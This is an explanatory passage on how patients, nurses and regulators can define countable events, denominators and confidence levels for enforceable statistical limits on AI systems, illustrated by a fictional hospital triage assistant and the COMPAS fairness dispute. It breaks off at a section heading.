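# How non-expert stakeholders can express enforceable statistical limits on AI behavior

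## What a statistical limit on an AI system consists of

A statistical limit is a rule that a defined event may occur at no more than a stated rate, with a stated confidence that the system keeps to it. Engineers and inspectors have long used such rules. Aviation standards allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion operating hours (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Buyers of manufactured goods accept or reject a shipment after counting the defective items in a sample. An AI system built by machine learning gets its behavior from data, so an inspector cannot tell by reading its code how often it will go wrong, but can test it on many cases and count the failures.

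Counting an AI system's failures is a statistician's job, but deciding what to count and how many failures are too many is a different kind of task. The people with the most at stake in those decisions (patients, nurses, loan applicants, and the regulators who act for them) often have no training in statistics or machine learning.

### From a fear to a limit

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI assistant to sort patients' messages to their doctors into "urgent" and "can wait". At a public meeting, patients say they fear the assistant will tell someone with an emergency to wait.

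The fictional hospital's fear is realistic. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within weeks of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor in 24 to 48 hours when the right advice was to go to the emergency department.

A tester cannot measure a fear. The patients and the hospital turn it into a limit by settling six things.

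| Part | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Event | The assistant marks a message "can wait" although a panel of physicians judges it urgent |
| Population | All urgent messages that patients of this hospital send |
| Maximum rate | 2% of urgent messages |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Test | Physicians label a random sample of messages without seeing the assistant's answers; a tester counts the events among 500 urgent ones |
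| Consequence of failing | The hospital does not switch the assistant on, and nurses go on reading every message |

The population is the part that people most easily leave out. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 messages are urgent. A limit of 2% of urgent messages allows one or two misses per 1,000 messages, while a limit of 2% of *all* messages allows 20, a quarter of the urgent ones. A vendor could truthfully describe either limit as a 2% error rate.

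The period over which harm is counted also matters. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) observe in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that harm can look improbable in a single interaction but close to certain over a year. If the hospital receives 4,000 urgent messages a year, an assistant that just meets the 2% limit will miss about 80 of them. Patients who are asked to agree to the limit should be told both figures.

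### The vocabulary, with numbers

The assistant can make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of urgent messages that it marks "can wait". Missing 10 of 500 urgent messages gives a rate of 2%. Its false positive rate is the share of non-urgent messages that it flags as urgent. Flagging 460 of 4,600 non-urgent messages gives a rate of 10%. Medical papers often report the complements of these rates, sensitivity (98% here) and specificity (90%).

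The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition is truly present, for instance 80 urgent messages in 1,000, or 8%. A low base rate makes "percent correct" almost useless as a measure of safety. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, ran a real test similar to the hospital's on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, missed 162 of the 165 but was still right about 91% of all messages, because most messages held no hazard. A much simpler statistical classifier missed only 5 but flagged 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. That classifier would do better under a limit on misses alone, but it would be of little use to the nurses.

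To count misses, the tester needs a reference standard, an independent judgment to check the assistant's answers against. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label each message without seeing any tool's answer.

A sample is the set of cases that the tester tries, such as 500 urgent messages standing in for every urgent message the hospital will receive. How well the sample represents those messages depends on how the tester chose it. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that accuracy on a fixed set of test questions may differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the ChatGPT Health test, the 64 emergency responses came from four written cases covering two conditions, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such failure in 128 further responses about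 stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The 52% failure rate is therefore alarming evidence about particular cases, but a poor estimate of how often real patients with emergencies would get bad advice. To test a limit that covers all urgent messages, the tester needs to draw the sample at random from all of them.

Even a random sample can, by chance, show a lower failure rate than the true one. The upper confidence bound accounts for this by giving the highest true rate still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. If the assistant misses 4 of 500 urgent messages, the observed rate is 0.8% and the upper 95% bound is about 1.8%, so it passes. With 5 misses, the observed rate is 1% and the bound rises to about 2.1%, so it fails.

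A hypothesis test gives the same result. The tester assumes that the assistant breaks the limit, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. An assistant that misses exactly 2% of urgent messages will miss ten in 500 on average, but four or fewer in about 3% of such samples and five or fewer in about 6.5%. A 95% confidence level allows at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant with this miss rate, so an assistant passes only if it makes four or fewer misses.

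This way of testing puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. The simple classifier that missed 5 of 165 hazards had an observed false negative rate of 3%, and Basu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.3% to 6.9%. The classifier would fail the hospital's limit, although its true rate may well be below 2%. Failing means only that the tester has not shown the system to be good enough.

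One could place the burden the other way. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor may use the upper bound to be cautious or the lower bound to avoid needless regulation. They also warn that a provider could collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Using the upper bound removes the incentive to do this, because even no misses in 20 urgent messages gives an upper 95% bound of about 14%, seven times the hospital's maximum.

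### Two probabilities that readers confuse

The hospital's limit contains two probabilities. The maximum rate, 2%, is how often the assistant may fail patients. The 95% confidence level means that an assistant that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the assistant is right 95% of the time or that it may miss 5% of emergencies.

The 5% chance of wrongly passing is also a worst case, for an assistant whose miss rate is just over the limit. An assistant that misses 5% of urgent messages would pass the 500-message test less than once in a million attempts.

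Industrial inspectors use separate names for these ideas. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, distinguishes the defect level that a buyer would find unacceptable from the "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting a shipment that bad. It also defines a "producer's risk", the chance of rejecting a shipment of acceptable quality. The hospital's vendor has reason to care about this second risk, because an assistant that misses only 1% of urgent messages, half of what the limit allows, would still fail the 500-message test 56% of the time.

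Research papers make the confusion worse, because they use the same letters for different things. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), write a limit as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from the data. The function g measures undesirable behavior, and any value above zero breaks the limit. For the hospital, g would be the false negative rate minus 0.02, and δ (delta) would be 5%, the allowed chance that the algorithm returns a model with a false negative rate above 2%. Only D is random in the formula, so the probability concerns which data the algorithm receives and does not directly measure the risk to the next patient.

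One of their experiments shows how easily a reader can confuse the tolerance with δ. The task was to predict students' grades, and the limit was that the average prediction error for men and for women could differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. The tolerance and δ are both 0.05, by coincidence. The University of Massachusetts's plain-language account, *AI Safety*, adds to the confusion by describing δ as a cap on the probability that the algorithms "produce undesirable behavior", which a lay reader could easily take for the rate of harm.

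In Levy and Perl, by contrast, δ is the allowed failure rate and α (alpha) is the chance that the certificate is wrong. In one of their illustrations, δ is one in a billion and α is one in a hundred. NIST uses α for the producer's risk.

| | Highest failure rate allowed | Chance of passing a system that breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | Maximum rate, 2% | One minus the confidence level, 5% |
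| Thomas and colleagues | Inside g | δ |
| Levy and Perl | δ | α |
| NIST handbook | Lot tolerance percent defective | β |

If a regulator copied "δ = 0.05" from the first of these papers into a certificate of the kind Levy and Perl propose, the certificate would allow a system to fail in one case out of twenty. When drafting a limit, it is better to write out both probabilities in words.

### Who decides which part

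Four of the six parts are value judgments that the hospital cannot settle with statistics: whether a missed emergency is the event to worry about, whose messages belong in the count, whether 2% is tolerable, and what should happen to an assistant that fails. Levy and Perl's scheme separates value judgments from testing. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate, and testers then check whether the system meets it. Thomas and colleagues divide the work similarly for what they call Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only if a statistical test supports the limits the user set. The user has to recognize undesirable behavior, and the algorithm's designer has to work out how to prevent it.

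The confidence level determines how much risk patients bear that a system will be wrongly passed, so stakeholders should not leave it to the statistician, even though it looks technical. Levy and Perl have the authority fix only the failure rate and the range of inputs that the certificate covers, and leave α to the verification stage. Older practice gives the choice to the people responsible for the decision. An ASTM standard describes a US Environmental Protection Agency planning process in which planners specify the "decision maker's acceptable decision error rates". Lawmakers can also set the figure themselves. *7 CFR Part 43*, a set of rules on sampling plans in the US Code of Federal Regulations, puts the consumer's risk at a nominal ten percent.

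The test is mostly technical work. Statisticians work out the sample size, draw the sample and compute the bound. At a base rate of 8%, for example, they need about 6,250 messages to find 500 urgent ones. They should also tell the stakeholders how much more testing a stricter limit would require before anyone commits to it. Choosing the reference standard, however, involves a value judgment. Basu and colleagues used the majority opinion when their physicians disagreed. A hospital could instead treat a message as urgent if any one of the three physicians thought it was. That rule would enlarge the group of messages the assistant must not miss, and patients might well prefer it.

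Stakeholders also need to decide what happens when a system fails, and they can restrict its use instead of banning it. Basu and colleagues fixed two targets before their test. For sorting without a physician, a tool had to reach 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, and none did. For use with a clinician reviewing every flagged message, it had to catch at least 80% of hazards. Two arrangements did, though one of them raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. Stakeholders can write such a fallback into the limit in advance, so that nobody has to improvise one under pressure from the vendor after a failure.

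### What makes a limit enforceable

A limit is enforceable if an outsider can run the test, the result is pass or fail, and the result has consequences. The outsider needs to be able to send the assistant messages and record its answers, but doesn't need its code. Suitable messages may be harder to get. Privacy law prevents Basu and colleagues from publishing their patients' texts, so they release them only to researchers who apply. A hospital that wants an enforceable limit has to arrange access to such messages for the tester beforehand.

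"Acceptable risk" without a number does not meet this definition. Under the EU AI Act text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". This wording does not specify an event to count or a rate to compare the count with, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant and both be consistent with it. Without an agreed line between pass and fail, there is no definite basis for a penalty.

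The same article does require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. It sets no threshold itself, which is sensible in a law that covers both hiring software and tools for judges, since no single number could suit both. But Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission has offered no specific method for calculating the risk. Because providers carry out much of the assessment themselves, they can choose whichever interpretation of probability gives the most convenient answer, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". In the hospital's case, a vendor could divide misses by all messages, report a 2% miss rate, and judge that acceptable even though the assistant tells one in four emergency patients to wait.

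## Turning a concern into an event that can be counted

If a limit doesn't specify the denominator, a vendor can choose one that makes its results look better. The people who write the limit prevent this by defining, before any testing, what counts as one event and what the tester divides the count by.

### From bad cases to a counting rule

Turning a concern into a countable event starts with concrete cases, because people who cannot define a harm can often recognize one. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) listed harms that language models do to people with disabilities. They held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, and testers and disabled contributors also tried out models. One example is a model that tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. They sorted the harms into twelve categories, and disabled contributors could veto any category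 they did not find meaningful. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) needed fewer people to test health chatbots in India. Five civil-society organizations advised on topics and scoring criteria, and fifteen paid community members wrote the questions and scored the answers.

In the fictional hospital, patients and nurses would collect past messages that the assistant must not leave waiting. Someone then has to write a rule that two strangers would apply alike. "The assistant tells someone with an emergency to wait" is not precise enough. A daughter may write from her own account about her father's chest pain. The assistant may mark a message "can wait" but advise calling an ambulance. A patient may write again an hour later and get a correct answer the second time. The hospital could settle all three cases like this:

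> A miss is one message that the assistant marks "can wait" although at least two of three physicians, who have not seen that mark, judge that the person described in the message needs same-day care. The assistant's advice and any later messages do not affect whether it counts as a miss. A message too vague to judge counts as urgent. No answer from the assistant within ten minutes counts as "can wait".

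Without the last two sentences, an analyst could drop awkward cases after seeing the results. Suppose the assistant wrongly marks 40 of 800 urgent messages "can wait" and crashes on another 30. The miss rate is 5.2% if the analyst leaves out the crashes and 8.8% if the crashes count as misses.

### One trial, five rates

Suppose the hospital tries the assistant for 73 days while nurses continue to read every message. Patients send 10,000 messages, 800 of them urgent. The assistant misses 40 of the urgent messages and never crashes. All the rates below describe this trial.

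| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 misses | 10,000 messages | 0.4% |
| 40 misses | 8,320 messages marked "can wait" | 0.5% |
| 40 misses | 800 urgent messages | 5% |
| 36 patients with at least one miss | 500 patients who sent an urgent message | 7.2% |
| 31 days with at least one miss | 73 days | 42% |

Different people need different rates. A patient who has just read "can wait" would want to know the second rate, and a manager deciding whether a nurse must be on call every day would want to know the last. The patients' limit uses the third rate because they were worried about emergencies.

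Formal notation makes the denominator visible. In the logic that Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, uses for such requirements, the hospital's maximum rate would read

urgent ⊃ P[0, 0.02] (marked "can wait").

The part before the ⊃ sign is the condition, and the brackets give the permitted range of the probability. If a drafter moved "urgent" to the other side, as in P[0, 0.02] (urgent and marked "can wait"), the limit would apply to all messages, and the trial's 0.4% would satisfy it. Fairness measures also conflict partly because they count different people in the denominator.

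### When labelers disagree

Before the main test, at least two people should label the same cases without consulting each other. Simple percent agreement is misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two physicians each call 80 of 1,000 messages urgent, but only 50 of these are the same messages. They agree on 94% of all messages, yet they would agree on about 85% if each had picked 80 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

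kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Whether the assistant passes can depend on whether the 60 disputed messages count as urgent. If it misses 1 of the 50 messages that both physicians call urgent and 12 of the disputed ones, its miss rate is 2% when "urgent" requires both physicians and 12% when one is enough.

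Kim and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. Two raters judged each of 525 model responses and disagreed on 143, with an average kappa of 0.31. Of the responses they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. After a fifth rater settled the disputes, the harm rate over all responses was 23.6%. Counting every disputed response as harmful would have raised the rate to 40%, and counting none would have lowered it to about 13%. Whether the model met a 20% limit would therefore have depended on the rule for counting disputed responses.

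Low agreement can mean that the rule is vague, in which case the labelers should discuss the disputed cases, add examples to the rule and label a fresh batch. But sometimes people understand the rule and still disagree. Kim and colleagues' raters agreed least about pity and about erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), and each rater gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points to similar differences between demographic groups and warns that a majority vote can discard the views of those most exposed to a harm. More training for the labelers won't resolve these differences, so the stakeholders have to decide whose judgment defines the event.

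### When an AI model does the grading

Physicians' time is expensive, so the hospital may want a second AI model to check the assistant's answers. This grader will make errors too. Suppose it catches 90% of real misses (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of other answers (its specificity). In a second trial of 10,000 messages, it flags 3% of the answers as misses.

Some of those flags are real misses and some are false alarms. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out,

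observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Of the grader's 300 flags, about 102 were real misses and 198 were false alarms, and the grader overlooked another 12 misses. The 114 real misses are 1.1% of all messages, but 14% of the urgent ones if 800 were urgent again.

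The correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. At 97%, the estimate would fall to zero, and at 99%, it would rise to 2.2%. To measure both of the grader's error rates, people have to label a calibration set, a batch of answers that the grader also judges. With 100 real misses and 500 other answers in that set, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 2.4% of all messages. Having the grader check more messages would hardly narrow this interval, because over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

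A grader that misses most failures is of little use even with the correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. When such a grader finds no failures, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down. The paper also warns that putting its sensitivity figure and observed rate into the formula gives only a rough illustration, because the first refers to kinds of failure and the second to single turns of a conversation.

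Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also found that the correction becomes unstable when its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to zero, and that the divisor can change with the system under test. For one grader of biology answers, the divisor was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing the first model's calibration for the second in such a case can make the better model look worse. The hospital's physicians would therefore need to recheck the grader whenever the vendor updates the assistant.

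### Stating the event without formulas

Patients and nurses don't have to write this notation. They can mark which past outcomes were harmful, which the UMass tutorial on Seldonian algorithms lists as one possible interface. They can also supply test cases.

*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that every interested group, including activists and journalists, assemble its own "stress test", a set of examples with a pass mark fixed in advance. A set can hold a single example if one such mistake is enough to make a system unacceptable, such as a photo system giving a person a non-human label. Groups can keep their examples from the developer, who might otherwise train the system on them. The examples must be real and correctly labeled, because a dishonest group could use invented or mislabeled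 ones to make any system fail.

The hospital's nurses could build a stress test from 50 messages from past emergencies. Passing it would not show that the assistant stays within the 2% limit, because the nurses picked the messages by hand. But the test would show whether the counting rule covers the cases people had in mind, and passing it could be a separate requirement. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests storing such concerns as tests that can be rerun on every new version, since workshop findings often end up in reports that can't be run as tests.

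### Letting an AI model write the formal rule

Stakeholders can also describe the event in ordinary language and have an AI model translate it into a rule. Most of the evidence on this comes from software and robotics, and it shows that a well-formed rule often doesn't match what people meant.

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to statistical limits, because its formal queries estimate the probability that something happens within a given time. A Gemini model wrote the queries from descriptions of three robot scenarios. Of 72 queries, 69 were valid in form, but only 56 (77.8%) were judged to have the right meaning, 31 of them by an AI grader. In an earlier step, when the model picked the requirements out of the text, it missed 28 of 71 and added some that nobody had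 stated, such as a safe following distance.

Results are worse when the translator can see a faulty system. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a program that did not meet it, and asked for a formal rule to check the program against. Only about a quarter of 903 faulty programs got a faithful rule. The strongest model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, wrote valid rules for 81% of the programs and a smaller model for 54%, but their shares of faithful rules were 26% and 25%. The true share for GPT-5.5 may be higher, because the researchers could not classify 303 of its rules and did not count them as faithful. Some of the wrong rules described what the faulty program did. A hospital should therefore have the patients' words translated before the translator, human or AI, sees how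 the assistant behaves.

Translators also drop conditions. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), AI-written rules about who may open a file left out the ownership condition 60% of the time. Automatic checks against the original text reduced this to zero. In a statistical limit, dropping a condition changes the denominator, so "2% of urgent messages" becomes "2% of messages".

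Mathematical proof does not protect against a wrong rule. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that one author reviewed 300 formal problem statements by hand, and that the project found errors in 14. Nine of the 14 were found only through this review, after the wrong statements had already been proved.

Only the people who had the concern can say whether a rule captures it, and concrete examples are the best way to ask them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a tool that finds inputs on which competing readings of a request give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The hospital could show patients the daughter's message about her father's chest pain and ask, "If the assistant marks this 'can wait', is that a miss?"

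But a few examples are not enough. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) collected students' attempts to formalize short sentences and found 312 different wrong versions of "A professor cannot teach colleagues". They then had GPT-5 write test cases for such sentences. With one example that obeys the sentence and one that breaks it, an average of 38% of the wrong versions went undetected. With five of each, 6.4% did. People still need to check the examples, because GPT-5 repeatedly made the same mistake as many students, taking "colleagues" to mean all other professors.

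Showing users the finished rule is less reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface built around a written specification helped people find an AI agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) avoids written rules by letting users click on the parts of a web application that should or should not change. Its rules have the form P(event | action) = probability, which would suit a statistical limit, but so far the probability can only be 0 ("never") or 1 ("always").

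### Counts that miss the harm

An event can be precisely defined and still be the wrong one to count. People often count a proxy because the data are at hand. Lopez-Paz and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will offend again. Its data recorded new arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant. The hospital's proxy might be complaints, or patients who write again within a day. A proxy is suspect if the vendor could improve the number without helping anyone, for example by making the complaint form harder to find. It is also suspect if stakeholders can easily name harmed people it leaves out, such as a patient who gave up on the hospital and called an ambulance.

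Some harms never produce a report. Kim and colleagues describe a user who is afraid to leave the house and asks for everything that could go wrong outside. A model that supplies the list feeds the fear, but the user has no reason to complain because the answer looks correct. Similarly, a patient whom the assistant wrongly tells to wait may trust the advice and never learn of the mistake. A complaint count near zero is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if physicians label a random sample of messages and find misses that no patient reported.

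## Choosing among fairness measures that cannot all be met

The hospital's limit covers all urgent messages together, so an assistant can meet it while missing a larger share of one group's emergencies than another's. Suppose patients over 65 send a third of the messages but half of the urgent ones. An assistant that misses none of their emergencies and 4% of younger patients' emergencies still meets the 2% limit. Patients who object have to say which groups the tester should compare, and on which measure. The choice of measure matters because some fairness measures cannot be met together. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.

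### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk".

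| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk, so both kinds of error favored white defendants.

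Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now Equivant), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignore the two groups' different base rates of reoffending. Northpointe grouped defendants by their rating instead. Among defendants rated higher risk in ProPublica's table, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest, so a judge could interpret the rating almost the same way for both groups.

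The two sides would disagree even if the data were perfect, but the data do have flaws. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found errors in matching people to their criminal records in almost 4%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a further problem in the two-year files.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the figures on both sides:

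false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The last factor determines how many true cases the tool flags, and PPV determines how many false alarms come with them. At a PPV of 70%, there are three false alarms for every seven true cases flagged. A group with a higher base rate has a higher false positive rate because it has more true cases, and so more false alarms, and also has fewer non-cases.

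Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 (base rate 50%) | 300 (base rate 30%) |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| False alarms | 150 | 90 |
| Non-cases | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A designer can make the false positive rates equal only by letting another measure differ between the groups. To lower group A's rate to 13% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 70% of group A's true cases. To raise group B's rate to 30% while still catching 70% of its true cases, the tool would have to flag so many more people that its PPV for group B fell to 50%.

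In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for black ones, its false positive rates would still have been about 45% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Changing the cutoff does not remove the imbalance. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cutoff of 7, and the equation makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable at any cutoff where PPV is equal.

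The equation shows that a tool cannot be fair in both senses at these base rates, but it does not show which sense to give up, so it does not prove Northpointe right. Part of the gap in base rates may also come from unequal policing, since the data count arrests rather than crimes committed.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect sentences under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk the longer of two penalties. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the two penalties times the difference in the groups' chances of a high rating. If the longer penalty is 12 months more, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Stakeholders may find it easier to judge 2.6 months than a gap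 of 21 percentage points in false positive rates.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions that such scores should meet:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 30%, 30% are true cases in each group. Otherwise a decision-maker has a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the group.
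- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: non-cases have the same average score in each group. Otherwise the non-cases in one group get higher risk scores without having done anything to warrant them.

They proved that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of non-cases. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

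p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which is the same as p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human experts as well as algorithms.

### When nearly equal is good enough

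Neither exception is common, but few people insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. In experiments on five real datasets, they found models that came close to equality on several supposedly incompatible measures at once. Such models can be easier to find when the tool selects only a few people, such as when a lender has few loans to give.

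How much a tolerance helps depends on the groups' base rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 73% in group A and 68% in group B, and misses 30% of true cases in both. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of about 26% and 22%, so all three measures are within 5 points across the groups. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, the false positive rates are about 26% and 14%, and the 12-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance.

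Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a tool can approximately meet all three of their fairness conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a version that is easy to apply when people want both groups to have the same average score. The gap between the groups' average scores and the gap between their calibration errors must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, a tool that gives both groups an average score of 40% understates the risk in the first group by 10 points and overstates it in the second by 10.

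More accuracy eases the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for any score that is calibrated over the whole population,

weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance = mean squared error × (a group's share of true cases − its share of non-cases).

Among black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, black defendants made up 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without, so the last factor is about 0.12. Halving the squared error would halve the total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin's experiments suggest that many existing fairness methods mostly move unfairness between measures. A stakeholder who hears that a vendor has "fixed" one measure should therefore ask to see the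 others from before and after the fix, and not just the total, because violations in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

A designer can also apply different measures at different stages. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a tool can have calibrated scores while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. Unless those decisions are perfect, their positive predictive value (PPV) will still differ between groups if the base rates do.

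### The complaint behind each measure

Each fairness measure corresponds to a complaint that a particular person might make, so stakeholders can discuss whose complaint matters most instead of choosing between formulas.

| Measure | What should be equal | Complaint it answers | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates | Share of true cases that the tool misses | "I had an emergency, and the assistant is more likely to miss emergencies in people my age." | A patient who needed urgent care |
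| Equal false positive rates | Share of non-cases that the tool flags | "I was never going to reoffend, but people like me get high ratings more often." | A defendant with no later arrest |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | "The tool makes more mistakes about us, whichever way you look at it." | A group that speaks for all its members |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who are true cases (PPV) | "I can't rely on a flag as much for some people as for others." | A nurse or judge who acts on flags |
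| Calibration within groups | Share of true cases at each score | "A 30% risk doesn't mean 30% for my patients." | A doctor who reads the scores |
| Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) | Share of people who get a given result | "Hardly any of us get hired, and I don't trust the records that are supposed to explain it." | A community that employers have long excluded |
| Conditional statistical parity | The same share, among people alike in some relevant way | "Women with my job and savings get fewer loans than men with the same." | A loan applicant |
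| Counterfactual fairness | One person's result if only the protected feature changed | "They would have said yes to a man." | A woman whom the bank refused |
| Consistency | Results of similar individuals | "My colleague has the same finances and got the loan." | Any refused applicant |

The technical names can mislead, because a "positive" result is good for the person in some settings and bad in others. In lending, "equal opportunity" means that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of a loan. Applied to COMPAS, the same formula would give future offenders in each group the same chance of being rated high risk, a result that is bad for them. A limit should therefore name the actual result, such as "refused a loan" or "told to wait".

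The choice of measure also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. People naturally worry about false positives when a flag leads to a penalty, but they worry more about false negatives, or being passed over, when it leads to help. Bell and colleagues describe a high school that offers tutoring to students who are likely to fail. The school might want equal false negative rates, so that it doesn't overlook struggling students in one group more often than in another. It could also want demographic parity, so that it selects equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students.

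The hospital's patients fear missed emergencies, so the first row of the table fits them best. Suppose that in both age groups the assistant misses 2% of urgent messages and flags 10% of non-urgent ones. Urgent messages make up 12% of older patients' messages and 6% of younger patients'. About 57% of the flags on older patients' messages are then correct, but only 38% of the flags on younger patients'. The nurses might reasonably complain, since they could start to take younger patients' flags less seriously. The patients can still decide to accept the difference as long as nurses read every flagged message.

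Stakeholders should ask for "a miss rate of at most 2% in each age group" rather than "equal miss rates in both age groups". A vendor could equalize the rates by making the better one worse. A ceiling for each group removes that option. It also avoids much of the conflict between measures, because the impossibility results apply to requirements that measures be equal across groups. A sufficiently accurate assistant can keep both its error rates below fixed ceilings in every group, whatever the base rates are.

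### What people without training choose

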